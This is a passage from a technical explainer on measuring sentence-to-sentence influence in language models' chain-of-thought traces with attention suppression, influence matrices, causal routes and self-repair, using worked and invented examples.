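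Sometimes the focus on the written token is an advantage. Suppose the model wrote "Wait" and changed course. The baseline gave that token a 3% chance, and suppression cuts the chance to 0.3%. The log probability falls by 2.30, but the KL divergence, treating all other tokens as one, is only 0.042 because the baseline gave "Wait" little weight. The change in log probability is more informative if the researcher wants to know why this particular trace changed course where it did.

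A signed score can show whether blocking attention made an answer more or less likely, which an unsigned score cannot. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained models of a few billion parameters on puzzles that require working out the rule behind a few example grids. For one prompt, they blocked attention to the system message, the examples or the test grid in windows of five layers, and measured the change in the average log probability of the answer's tokens. In a model based on Qwen3-1.7B, blocking the examples in early layers made the answer more likely, while blocking them after roughly layer 13 made it less likely. A KL score would have shown influence in both places, but not that the effect changed direction. Nishat and colleagues stress that this result, from one selected prompt, is an illustration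 and not evidence about such models in general.

They report the effect as a relative change. If ℓ₀ is the average log probability per token without masking and ℓₘ the average with it, the change in percent is:

$$\Delta_{\%}=\frac{\ell_m-\ell_0}{|\ell_0|}\times 100$$

Dividing by the absolute value of the baseline keeps the sign of the change. But Nishat and colleagues warn that the sizes of these relative changes are comparable only within one model. A confident model has an average log probability close to zero, so the same absolute change produces a larger percentage. A drop of 0.1 is a 10% change if the baseline average was −1 and a 200% change if it was −0.05. The same problem arises between sentences within a trace, where a line of routine arithmetic that the model predicts almost perfectly could show a very large relative change after a slight disturbance. This measure is therefore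 a poor choice for an influence matrix.

### Other measures

Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the question of order. It averages P and Q into a midpoint distribution M, then averages the KL divergences of P and Q from M:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Total variation is a still simpler measure. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' probabilities with and without suppression, which equals the amount of probability that suppression moved from some tokens to others. The table gives all the measures for the three-token example.

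| Measure | Value | Possible range | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence, baseline first | 0.184 | 0 to infinity | No |
| KL divergence, suppressed first | 0.192 | 0 to infinity | No |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.046 | 0 to 0.693 | No |
| Total variation | 0.300 | 0 to 1 | No |
| Change in log probability, first token written | −0.560 | Unlimited | Yes |
| Change in log probability, second token written | +0.693 | Unlimited | Yes |
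| Relative change, first token written | −157% | No lower limit, up to 100% | Yes |
| Relative change, second token written | +43% | No lower limit, up to 100% | Yes |

Because Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed the logarithm of 2, it hardly distinguishes between large changes. If the baseline gives "19" a probability of 0.999, and suppression lowers this to 0.01 in one case and 0.0001 in another, the Jensen–Shannon values are 0.66 and 0.69, while the KL divergences are 4.6 and 9.2. This probably matters little, since "19" has become very unlikely in both cases. The upper limit also keeps any one token from dominating a plain mean, which removes much of the reason for averaging logarithms.

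Total variation can be small even when an unlikely word's probability changes by a large factor. For "Wait", it is only 0.027, even though suppression made the word ten times less likely. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem when they used the probability of the right answer as their metric. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", using altered prompts in which the right name had an average probability of 0.03. Two attention heads are known to make the right name less likely, but here they could lower its probability by at most 0.03, and one of them didn't stand out from the other heads by this metric. It did stand out when they used KL divergence or the difference between the two names' logits.

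Logits, unlike probabilities, aren't squeezed towards zero when an answer is unlikely. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of multiple-choice questions, points out that logits can reveal components that push an answer down, which may look the same after the softmax as components that leave it alone. But the scale of logits differs between models, and a single logit can rise merely because all of them do. Taking the difference between two logits fixes the second problem, and Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when metrics disagree. To use it with attention suppression, someone has to name the alternative, such as "20" against "19" in sentence 43 (or the first digits, if the tokenizer splits numbers). That works well for following up one interesting link but not for scoring 10,300 pairs.

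KL divergence is therefore a sensible default for a full matrix, with the change in log probability stored next to it to give the sign. Heimersheim and Nanda still recommend computing several metrics, since this takes little compute compared with running the model, and agreement between metrics is stronger evidence than any single one.

### Distance, length and confidence

Even a well-chosen score is hard to compare across a whole trace, because it varies with things other than whether one sentence used another.

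The distance between sentences has the most visible effect. JeaniceK and colleagues found that sentences depended most strongly on the sentence directly before them, so they penalized adjacent pairs when linking high-scoring pairs into chains. Bogdan and colleagues leave out pairs up to four sentences apart when they average a sentence's effects on the rest of the trace. For scores based on attention weights, they acknowledge that the same rule "will not fully address proximity effects". The rule also discards real dependencies. For example, when the model adds five numbers in four consecutive sentences, each sum after the first depends on the previous one.

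A simple correction is to compare each pair with other pairs at the same distance. If I(s,t) is the log-averaged score, the corrected score is:

$$I_{\mathrm{corr}}(s,t)=I(s,t)-\operatorname{median}\{\,I(u,v): v-u=t-s\,\}$$

Suppose a pair two sentences apart has a geometric mean divergence of 0.02, where 0.04 is typical for that distance, and a pair 30 sentences apart has 0.004, where 0.001 is typical. The corrected scores are ln(0.02/0.04) = −0.69 and ln(0.004/0.001) = 1.39. The distant pair now ranks higher, although its raw divergence is one fifth as large. Using the median instead of the mean as the typical value keeps a few strong links from raising it.

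A trace of 144 sentences has 143 pairs at distance 1, 44 at distance 100 and only one at distance 143, which would always get a corrected score of zero. The researcher should therefore group long distances into ranges or pool several traces. The corrected score shows which links are unusually strong for their distance, but the raw score is still the better estimate of how much a prediction changed.

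The lengths of both sentences affect the score. Hiding a long source removes more information and cuts more attention edges than hiding a short one like "Hmm, let's see". Dividing by the source's length would give the influence per token, but it would penalise a long sentence that contains one crucial number. A longer target increases the sum, while the averages dilute changes confined to a few tokens more heavily.

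The model's confidence affects the score because a confident prediction is hard to move. *Learning to Infer* gives a bound for this: if no logit changes by more than c, the baseline-first KL divergence is at most:

$$e^{2c}\,\bigl(1-\max_x P(x)\bigr)$$

If a model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, lowering one token's logit by 1 produces a divergence of 0.120. If it gives one token 99% and the other 1%, lowering the likelier token's logit by 1 produces a divergence of 0.007, about 17 times smaller. (The bound is 0.074 in this case, so it is far from tight.) A target full of near-certain tokens will therefore tend to score low against every source, and log averaging strengthens this tendency.

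A score that gives uncertain tokens more weight can miss the dependencies the researcher is looking for if it measures uncertainty only by the baseline's entropy (the average surprise of its own prediction). If the model gives "19" a probability of 99.9% only because it can attend to the source, the baseline entropy at that token is close to zero. The token then gets almost no weight, even though hiding the source reduces the probability to 50%. Averaging the entropies of the baseline and suppressed runs avoids this, because the suppressed run has higher entropy at that token.

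Some comparisons need fewer corrections. When a researcher asks which earlier sentence most influenced one particular target, the target's length and the baseline's confidence are the same for every candidate, so only distance and the source's length can distort the ranking. For comparisons across the whole matrix, a regression can correct for all these factors at once. It predicts the log-averaged score from the logarithm of the distance, the lengths of both sentences and the target's average entropy. The residual, which is the part of the score the regression fails to predict, is the corrected score. Like the distance correction, the regression can remove real influence. If long sentences really do influence later ones more because they contain more information, it subtracts that influence too.

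## Reading an influence matrix

Scoring every pair of sentences in a trace gives a table called the influence matrix. Half of it is empty, because a sentence can only influence later ones. Take this invented trace:

1. Pens cost 3 dollars each.
2. Anna buys 4 pens.
3. So the pens cost 12 dollars.
4. Now, is there a discount?
5. Yes, members get 2 dollars off.
6. Anna is a member.
7. So she pays 10 dollars.

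The next table gives made-up scores for it, as geometric mean divergences in thousandths of a nat. Columns are source sentences and rows are target sentences.

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 | Source 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target 2 | 22 | | | | | |
| Target 3 | 50 | 60 | | | | |
| Target 4 | 3 | 4 | 25 | | | |
| Target 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 45 | | |
| Target 6 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 5 | 28 | |
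| Target 7 | 4 | 6 | 35 | 7 | 40 | 30 |

A column shows which later sentences a source influenced, and a row shows which earlier sentences influenced a target. Column 3 shows that the cost of the pens affected the sentence right after it and the final price, but had little effect on the sentences between them. Row 7 shows that the final price depended mainly on sentences 3, 5 and 6.

Bogdan and colleagues also use this layout, with sources along the horizontal axis and darker colours for higher scores. In their project on legal reasoning, JeaniceK and colleagues put sources on the vertical axis instead, so row 2, column 5 holds the effect of removing sentence 2 on sentence 5. Readers can tell which layout a published matrix uses by checking which half is empty. If the scores fill the lower left, as they do here, the columns are sources.

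### Stripes, bands and peaks

A dark column suggests a sentence that much of the later text depended on, and a dark row suggests one that drew on many earlier sentences. Bogdan and colleagues describe an example of each in a matrix they computed by resampling, where a score is the change in the probability that a later sentence appears at all. The problem is to find how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Sentence 63, which subtracts one count from the other, produces a vertical band because its presence raised the probability of six later sentences by 0.16 to 0.28. Those six sentences all express doubt or check the work. Sentence 32, a question about whether the count includes all of 440–449, has a horizontal band because four earlier sentences each raised its probability by 0.06 to 0.12.

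A stripe in an attention-suppression matrix may also appear just because the source sentence is long or the model was unsure of the words in the target sentence.

The scores next to the empty half form the band near the diagonal. A sentence can affect the next one for many reasons. For example, it may introduce a sum that the next sentence writes out, or the next sentence may refer back to it with "that" or "it". Since nearly every trace has this band, you learn little about a particular trace from seeing it. A gap in the band can be more informative, because it may mark where the model started on something that didn't depend on the previous sentence.

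Repetition can produce a second line parallel to the diagonal. In the trace about binary digits, sentences 50 to 58 redo the arithmetic of sentences 23 to 32, almost sentence by sentence. If hiding a sentence of the first calculation mainly affected its copy, the high scores would form a line 26 or 27 sentences away from the diagonal. JeaniceK and colleagues saw a similar line when they removed sentences from the indictment instead of the trace. The sentences most affected were those that restated the missing facts, and the model restated them in roughly the original order.

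An isolated peak is a high score far from the diagonal with much lower scores around it. In the invented table, the link from sentence 3 to sentence 7 scores 35, while adjacent cells score between 3 and 9. A peak like this is worth following up because neither the closeness of the two sentences nor a generally dark row or column can explain it.

### From matrix to graph

To turn the matrix into a graph, the researcher draws each sentence as a point and adds an arrow from source to target wherever the score exceeds a threshold. The arrows all point forward in the text, so the graph has no loops, which makes it a directed acyclic graph. What the graph seems to show depends on the threshold, as the invented trace illustrates.

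| Threshold | Number of arrows | Arrows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 9 | Every sentence to the next one, plus 1→3, 3→7 and 5→7 |
| 32 | 5 | 1→3, 2→3, 4→5, 3→7 and 5→7 |
| 42 | 3 | 1→3, 2→3 and 4→5 |

With a threshold of 20, the trace looks like a chain with a few shortcuts. At 32, it looks like a tidy argument in which two results combine into a third, but sentence 6 is missing, even though Anna gets the discount only because she is a member. At 42, the final price doesn't appear to depend on anything.

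A fixed threshold also treats easy and hard targets alike, so a sentence that the model predicts confidently may get no arrows. Keeping the strongest two or three sources of every target instead gives each sentence some sources, even sentences that suppression hardly affected. Keeping a fixed share of all pairs is also possible, but the number of arrows then depends on the length of the trace, not on how strongly its sentences are connected. Applying the distance correction first changes the graph again. In the invented table, it would rank 4→7 (raw score 7) above 2→3 (raw score 60).

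I̶t̶ seems best to draw the graph at several thresholds and rely only on the arrows that survive most of them.

A path of arrows also doesn't necessarily mean that its first sentence influences its last. The invented graph has arrows 1→3 and 3→7, but the score for 1→7 is only 4. Each arrow is a separate measurement, so the researcher should look up the score for the two ends of the path.

Similar-looking graphs can come from different methods. The website that Bogdan and colleagues released with their paper draws traces as directed graphs, but its arrows come from resampling rather than attention suppression. They also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read each trace and list the earlier sentences that each sentence depends on. They asked it to include a path from the early sentences to the final answer, so a graph built from those lists would be connected partly because they requested it. The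 blog post *Tracing causal structure in LLM generated text* describes a graph for the small model Qwen3-1.7B, built by computing how sensitive the output is to each piece of context and then pruning the weaker links. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues fit a structural causal model, a set of equations that express each part of a trace in terms of the parts that influence it. Its importance parameters replace separate pairwise scores, but drawing a sparse graph still requires deciding which parameters are too small to include.

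### The case of 66666

The best-known reading of a suppression matrix is Bogdan and colleagues' case study of a trace in which a model works out how many bits a hexadecimal number has. The trace has 74 sentences, numbered from 0. The model estimates 20 bits (sentences 2 to 11) and decides to check this (12 to 14). It converts the number to decimal, getting 419,430 (15 to 33), and calculates that this number needs 19 bits (34 to 41). It then notices the conflict (42 to 45), repeats its calculations (46 to 63), and returns to the conflict and suggests an explanation (64 to 66). The correct answer is 19, because the first hexadecimal digit, 6, is 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

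The researchers report five peaks in the matrix:

| Link | Sentences apart | Source | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12→43 | 31 | The model wants to verify the 20 bits by converting the number or looking for a "leading zero that might affect the bit count" | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." |
| 43→65 | 22 | "Now, according to this, it's 19 bits." | "So, why is there a difference?" |
| 12→66 | 54 | The same plan to verify the 20 bits | "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted." |
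| 32→46 | 14 | 419,424 + 6 = 419,430 | "Wait, let me check my calculations again." |
| 32→59 | 27 | 419,424 + 6 = 419,430 | "That seems correct." |

They read the first three links as a pattern of self-correction: the model proposes a wrong answer, detects a discrepancy, and resolves it. The last two links form a smaller pattern within it, in which the model finishes a calculation, decides to verify it, and confirms the result.

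The link 12→66 is the easiest to believe. No sentence from 13 to 65 mentions leading zeros, so a model that can't read sentence 12 has to come up with the explanation itself. But the two sentences also share the words "leading zero". *Llama See, Llama Do*, a study of how irrelevant context distracts language models, found that they give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. Hiding sentence 12 could therefore make "leading" less likely even if the model didn't use the idea. The divergences at single tokens would help distinguish copying from use of the idea. "Ah, perhaps because" comes before the shared words and has no words in common with sentence 12, so a large change there would be hard to attribute to copying.

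Sentence 58 repeats the sum in sentence 32 exactly, and sentence 59 is "That seems correct." Repeated words can't explain the link 32→59, because sentences 32 and 59 have none in common. It makes sense that the approval would depend on the earlier result, since the model could compare the new sum with it. The researchers describe the five links as local maxima, meaning that each score is higher than those around it. So hiding sentence 32 affected the approval more than it affected the repeated sum, which the model could work out from the line before.

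The link 12→43 fits the researchers' account less well. The model proposes a conversion in sentence 12 and states its result in sentence 43, so the link seems to run from a plan to its result. Neither sentence states the wrong answer, "20 bits". The model writes that answer in sentences 8 and 11 and recalls it in sentence 42, but none of the five links starts at 8 or 11 or ends at 42. If a conflict between two conclusions produces the discrepancy, as the researchers suggest, one would also expect a link from the wrong conclusion.

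Sentence 65 is a question about the difference between two answers, which the model had just restated as 19 bits in sentence 63 and 20 bits in sentence 64. It is surprising that sentence 43, much further back, stands out as a source. Perhaps the model was returning to the earlier conflict, as the researchers think. But sentences 64 and 65 also closely follow the pattern of sentences 42 to 44, which repeat the 20-bit estimate and then point out a mismatch, so the model may have been continuing a familiar sequence.

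The link 32→46 is the hardest to judge from the text. Bogdan and colleagues describe sentence 46 as the decision to verify the decimal conversion, but the sentence mentions only "my calculations". The first doubt about the decimal conversion appears in sentence 47.

It is also hard to tell how unusual the five peaks are. The 74 sentences form 2,701 pairs, of which 2,415 are more than four sentences apart. In a table of random numbers, about one cell in nine is higher than all eight of its neighbours, so the distant pairs would contain around 270 local maxima by chance. This figure is only a rough guide, because a real matrix is smoother than random numbers in some places and rougher in others. Still, the case for these five links depends on how high their peaks are, and the June 2025 version gives neither their scores nor the number of other peaks.

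A complete account of the self-correction would also have to cover sentences 68 to 72, even though sentence 66 looks like the resolution. The model returns to 20 bits in sentence 68, and sentence 71 is a question about which answer is correct. Sentence 72 gives a fuller explanation, which is that the number takes up 20 bits but the leading bits are zeros and don't count.

Bogdan and colleagues appropriately call this pattern a "tentative CoT circuit" (CoT stands for chain of thought, or written reasoning), since it comes from a single trace. They also generated an incorrect trace for the same problem, and comparing the two could show whether similar links appear when the model fails to correct itself. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), a later project by largely the same team, recommends studying distributions over many reasoning traces instead of single ones. For suppression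 matrices, this would mean matching sentences by their role, such as "first states the wrong answer", because sentence numbers and wording differ between traces. A researcher could then predict the links before looking at the scores, a much stricter test than explaining the peaks afterwards.

The matrix also doesn't identify every important sentence. Sentence 13, which proposes the conversion to decimal, has the highest importance in the trace when measured by resampling, but it appears in none of the five links.

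### Legal reasoning

JeaniceK and colleagues tried the approach outside mathematics in a five-day project at the end of ARENA 7.0, a training programme in AI safety research. They used Claude 4.5 Opus to write 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, and had R1-Distill-Llama-8B reason about each one and decide between "guilty" and "innocent". They mostly analysed 18 cases in which the model chose "innocent" in three to seven of ten runs.

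The band near the diagonal dominated the matrices, but there were also distant links. One of these, 3→19, connects two sentences about "the threshold" in a trace about a man caught with 47 grams of cocaine, who says it was for his own use. The prosecution's point that he exceeded a legal threshold of 28 grams appears in sentence 3 and again in sentence 19. The repeated wording is a more serious problem here than in 12→66, because the target sentence has almost the same meaning as the source.

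For the cocaine case, joining the links above a score cutoff gave the chain 3→17→18→19→24→25→26. It starts with the legal threshold, moves to whether the amount shows an intent to sell, goes through the arguments of both sides, and ends with the model leaning towards "innocent". Four of the six links still join neighbouring sentences, despite the penalty for adjacent pairs.

The researchers find the chain "fairly coherent", though repetitive. This is weak evidence that the model's reasoning followed the chain, since almost any selection of sentences from a coherent text, kept in order, will read like a summary. In a fairer test, people would compare such chains with random ones with the same gaps between sentences, without knowing which is which.

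When the team removed facts from the indictment, even the affected sentences far into the trace seemed to be restatements of those facts, not new inferences from them. The team suggests that finding such inferences would require hiding the restatements too, which they had no time to try. The project shows that the band and some distant links also appear with another model and another kind of task, but it doesn't establish that the distant links reflect legal reasoning.

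### Comparing whole traces

A matrix can also describe a trace as a whole. *Thought Anchors* claims, in the abstract of its October 2025 revision, that links between sentences can help predict how difficult a problem is and how sequential or diffuse the reasoning is in different subjects. The abstract gives no test details or effect sizes, so on its own it supports only the claim that such patterns exist.

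In sequential reasoning, each sentence depends mostly on the one before it, while in diffuse reasoning it depends a little on many. There are several ways to put a number on this. A simple one, which is not necessarily the team's, starts by dividing each source's score by the total for the target's row:

$$w(s,t)=\frac{e^{I(s,t)}}{\sum_{u<t}e^{I(u,t)}},\qquad N(t)=\frac{1}{\sum_{s<t}w(s,t)^2}$$

N(t), the effective number of sources, is 1 if a single sentence has all the influence on the target and 10 if ten sentences share it equally. In the invented trace about pens, sentence 5 has an effective number of 1.4, and 83% of the influence on it comes from the sentence just before. Sentence 7 has an effective number of 3.9, with only 25% from the sentence just before. Both figures are needed because a target can have a low effective number by depending on one distant sentence instead of the one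 just before it.

Trace length distorts this measure. If a target late in a long trace has one source with a score of 45 and 139 with a score of 2 each, only one source stands out, but the effective number is about 40 because the small scores add up. Harder problems usually lead to longer traces, so their reasoning would look more diffuse even if each sentence had just as few important sources. Predicting difficulty from the matrix is therefore informative only if it works better than predicting it from the number of sentences alone.

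## Direct influence, indirect influence and repeated information

A low score in an influence matrix can mean that the target didn't depend on the source. It can also mean that the source's content reached the target by a route that suppression leaves open. This invented trace is short enough to list every route:

1. The box holds 4 balls.
2. Adding 3 makes 7.
3. Doubling gives 14.

### Three routes and three interventions

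A causal graph of the trace has two points for each sentence, one for its words and one for its internal states (the vectors that the model computes at its tokens). An arrow runs from each sentence's words to its states. Attention adds arrows from the states of sentence 1 to those of sentences 2 and 3, and from the states of sentence 2 to those of sentence 3. While the model was writing, arrows also ran from the states of earlier sentences to the words of later ones, since the model wrote "7" after reading "4".

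Sentence 1 can therefore affect the prediction of "14" in three ways:

- **Reading:** the tokens of sentence 3 attend to sentence 1.
- **Internal states:** the tokens of sentence 2 attend to sentence 1 and store some of its content, and the tokens of sentence 3 attend to sentence 2.
- **Wording:** the 4 led the model to write "7", and the model doubles the 7.

The table shows what three interventions do to these routes.

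| Intervention | Reading | Internal states | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block only the target's tokens from the source | Cut | Open | Fixed |
| Block all later tokens from the source | Cut | Cut | Fixed |
| Replace the source and let the model write the rest again | Changed | Changed | Free to change |

Bogdan and colleagues block all later tokens from attending to a sentence, which they say aims to isolate its direct effect on another sentence. "Direct" here means that the influence doesn't depend on a change in the wording in between. If a researcher blocks only the target sentence's tokens, "direct" has a narrower meaning because it excludes influence through the internal states of sentence 2. Resampling, in which the model writes a replacement sentence and continues from there, measures the total effect through all routes.

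Suppressing sentence 1 for all later tokens may barely change the prediction of "14", because the model can still read "7" and double it. If the researcher instead changes the 4 to 5 and the model recomputes the rest, it should write 8 and then 16. These results are compatible because suppression shows whether the model still needed sentence 1 once it could read sentence 2, while recomputing shows whether a different number of balls in the box would have changed the answer.

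The two ways of blocking can also give different results. Suppose sentence 3 reads "Doubling gives 14 balls", and the word "balls" appears in sentence 1 but not in sentence 2. If the model stored the fact that it was counting balls in its states at "7" in sentence 2, the tokens of sentence 3 can still get the word from there when only they are blocked from reading sentence 1. Blocking all later tokens from reading sentence 1 prevents the model from storing that fact in sentence 2, so "balls" should become much less likely. For neighbouring sentences, such as 1 and 2, the two interventions are the same because no sentence lies between them.

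*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case. Its method traces a model's answer to the documents in the prompt by deleting parts of those documents while keeping the answer's text fixed. Suppose a model reads a person's birth year in a document and writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The method would probably find the source of the first sentence but might find none for the second, because the model can work out the age from the first.

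### From direct to total effects

In the box example, let the three numbers be x₁, x₂ and x₃, so that x₂ = x₁ + 3 and x₃ = 2x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 raises x₂ by 1, raising x₂ by 1 raises x₃ by 2, and x₁ has no direct effect on x₃. In a linear system like this one, the total effect is the product of the direct effects along each path, summed over all paths. The total effect of x₁ on x₃ is therefore 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, which matches the increase from 14 to 16.

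An influence matrix doesn't support this calculation because its scores have no sign and measure the effect of removing a sentence rather than changing it. Multiplying the scores for 1→2 and 2→3 therefore gives a number with no clear meaning.

One sentence can influence a second, and the second a third, without the first influencing the third. Mueller (2024) illustrates this in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* with a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks and survives. The boulder causes him to duck, and ducking causes him to survive, but the boulder doesn't cause his survival. In the box trace, suppose the third sentence were "That is fewer than 10". Changing the 4 to 5 changes the 7 to 8, and changing the 7 to 12 would change the third sentence. But changing the 4 to 5 doesn't change the third sentence, because 8 is still fewer than 10.

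Resampling measures total effects, but only for the replacements that the model tends to write. If the box in the problem holds 4 balls, the model will rarely write 5. It is more likely to write a plan or a remark in place of sentence 1 and take the 4 from the problem later. Macar and colleagues found that removed content often reappears in this way. They count how many times they have to intervene before it stops reappearing, which they call the sentence's resilience. They also compute a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, using only the continuations in which the content never reappears.

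### When several sentences supply the same fact

Now suppose the model repeats the number before using it: "The box holds 4 balls. So we start with 4. Adding 3 makes 7." The table gives invented probabilities for "7" when the researcher hides one or both mentions of the 4 from all later tokens. The divergences are calculated with all tokens other than "7" grouped into a single outcome. The log odds are ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of "7".

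| What the model can't read | Probability of "7" | KL divergence from baseline | Drop in log odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| First mention | 0.97 | 0.0019 | 0.42 |
| Second mention | 0.97 | 0.0019 | 0.42 |
| Both mentions | 0.20 | 1.48 | 5.28 |

Each mention looks irrelevant when tested alone, but the model needs at least one of them. This is overdetermination, in which each of several causes is enough to produce the effect. Mueller gives the standard example from philosophy, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and either rock alone would have broken it. Someone who tested the causes by removing one at a time would conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

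A related case is preemption, in which one cause keeps another from acting by acting first. An attention head might attend only to the latest mention of the 4, but attend to the earlier one if the latest is hidden. Hiding the latest mention would then give a low score even though the model had used that mention.

Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated exact overdetermination among the components of a large language model. More often, each cause adds something, so removing it has a small but measurable effect. The divergence of 0.0019 in the table is such an effect, but a researcher drawing a graph would probably set the threshold far above it.

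Two sentences can provide the same information without sharing any words. If the original trace continued with "That is 10 more than at the start", the model would need the 4 again. With sentence 1 hidden, it could work out the 4 from "Adding 3 makes 7". Searching the trace for repeated phrases would not reveal this overlap.

In the case study about binary digits, none of the five links starts at an early statement of the wrong answer, and overdetermination might explain why. Three sentences contain "20 bits" before the model notices the discrepancy, so hiding any one of them leaves two others. Hiding all three in one more pass would test this explanation. Bogdan and colleagues list overdetermination and independent sufficient causes among the problems their analyses don't yet solve.

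### The softmax can hide a repeated source

Repetition can produce low scores even within a single attention head. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example with three positions that have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. Masking either of the first two positions before the softmax moves its weight to the other and leaves the output at 1, an effect they call attention self-repair. The output changes to 0 only when both are masked.

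Zeroing the weights after the softmax would avoid the problem in this head. Removing one of the two positions would lower the output to 0.5, and removing both would lower it to 0, so each position would account for half of the output. Masking before the softmax is therefore more likely than zeroing after it to give repeated sentences low scores.

Gradients, which researchers often use as a cheap substitute for removing things one by one, have the same weakness. Let z be the model's output, a_j the attention score of position j, s_j its weight after the softmax, and g_j the rate at which the output changes with that weight. Then:

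$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j\sum_{k\neq j}s_k\,(g_j-g_k)$$

If all the positions that receive attention contribute equally, every difference g_j − g_k with nonzero weight is zero, and so is the gradient. In the example, each of the first two positions has a gradient of zero even though the head's whole output comes from them. Edin and colleagues reduce the problem by computing gradients with a flatter softmax, which approximates the effect of changing several scores together.

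A study of seven models with up to 9 billion parameters found attention self-repair in every input, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two largest attention scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each separately. However, the study measured this in cases selected because the positions made similar contributions. It shows that self-repair is common inside attention heads, but not how much self-repair lowers the score of a whole sentence.

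### Self-repair between components

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers from a language model and found that another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach it to cope with missing parts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads. They replaced a head's output with its output on other text and subtracted the change in the head's direct contribution from the change in the final logit. For example, if a head contributes 2 to the right token's logit and removing it lowers the logit by 0.5, the rest of the model has made up for the other 1.5. They found self-repair across model sizes and families, especially for heads in later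 layers, but it was imperfect and varied between texts.

When some attention heads are removed, others can compensate for much of the loss. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads are mainly responsible for supplying "Mary". Removing all three lowered the 2.57 logit margin between the two names by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the three main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

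Researchers disagree about what happens inside the model. The word "backup" suggests a component that switches on when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that many of these components were active all along, working against the one that the researcher removed. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. Instead of simply removing that signal, they lowered it in steps from its normal strength (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to its opposite (λ = −1). The contribution of a later component r to the verdict roughly followed a straight line:

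$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

If own_r is 1 and γ_r is −3, the component lowers the verdict by 2 in the intact model and raises it by 1 once the signal is gone. A researcher who compared only those two states would think that a backup had switched on. The effect of a real switch should stay constant until the signal falls below some level, but the effects of 68 of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested changed in proportion to the signal. They acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line, and most of their evidence comes from a single task.

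How to read a low score depends on its cause. Suppose a source adds 5 to the log odds of a token and a counterweight, responding to the source, takes away 2. Removing the source removes both contributions, so the log odds fall by 3, which is the correct net effect on the prediction but less than the source itself contributed. Now suppose there is no counterweight, but a dormant backup replaces 4 of the 5 when the source is removed. The log odds fall by only 1, and removing the backup as well would reveal the other 4.

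These studies removed parts of the model, whereas attention suppression leaves the model intact and hides part of the text. When the three main heads in GPT-2 are removed, the backup heads can still attend to "Mary" in the prompt. If a sentence is suppressed in every head, no backup head can attend to it. The model can then recover the content only from other sentences or from what it learned in training. Backup heads are therefore a bigger problem when researchers block only a single head or a few layers.

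Normalization can still reduce the effect of full suppression. Most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each part of a layer, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger. This may not matter much, since Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization.

### Hiding several sentences together

The most direct remedy is to hide all the suspected mentions of a fact at once. This takes one pass per group. If e(M) is the drop in log odds when the researcher hides the set of sentences M, the interaction between sentences 1 and 2 is:

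$$I_{12}=e(\{1,2\})-e(\{1\})-e(\{2\})$$

For the two mentions of the 4, this is 5.28 − 0.42 − 0.42, or 4.45 when calculated from the unrounded values. A large positive value suggests that the sentences can substitute for each other. Log odds work better here than KL divergences, which aren't additive.

It also helps to hide the whole group and then make one member readable again. In the example, restoring either mention raises the probability of "7" from 0.20 to 0.97, so each mention is sufficient. Hiding one at a time showed only that neither was necessary. Mueller similarly recommends testing model components by switching them on as well as off.

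It is hard to know which sentences to group. In the average trace of 144 sentences, the 143 possible sources form 10,153 pairs and 477,191 groups of three. Testing all the pairs would still miss the influence of a fact that appears in three sentences.

Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by removing a known set S first and then measuring how much the effect of each remaining component u grows. They prove that this growth is the sum of all the interactions between u and the members of S, whether they involve two components or more:

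$$e(u\mid S)-e(u)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq R\subseteq S} I_{R\cup\{u\}}$$

Here e(u | S) is the effect of removing u when S is already missing. To apply the method to sentences, we would keep one sentence hidden and suppress each of the other 142 in turn. If a sentence's score rises sharply, it is probably a substitute for the hidden one.

Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight known backup heads in GPT-2. It ranked a backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. But they had to supply the right three heads to remove first. With other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, worse than chance. They also proved that no score based only on the intact model and single removals can always distinguish a dormant backup from a component that does nothing.

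### Shapley values

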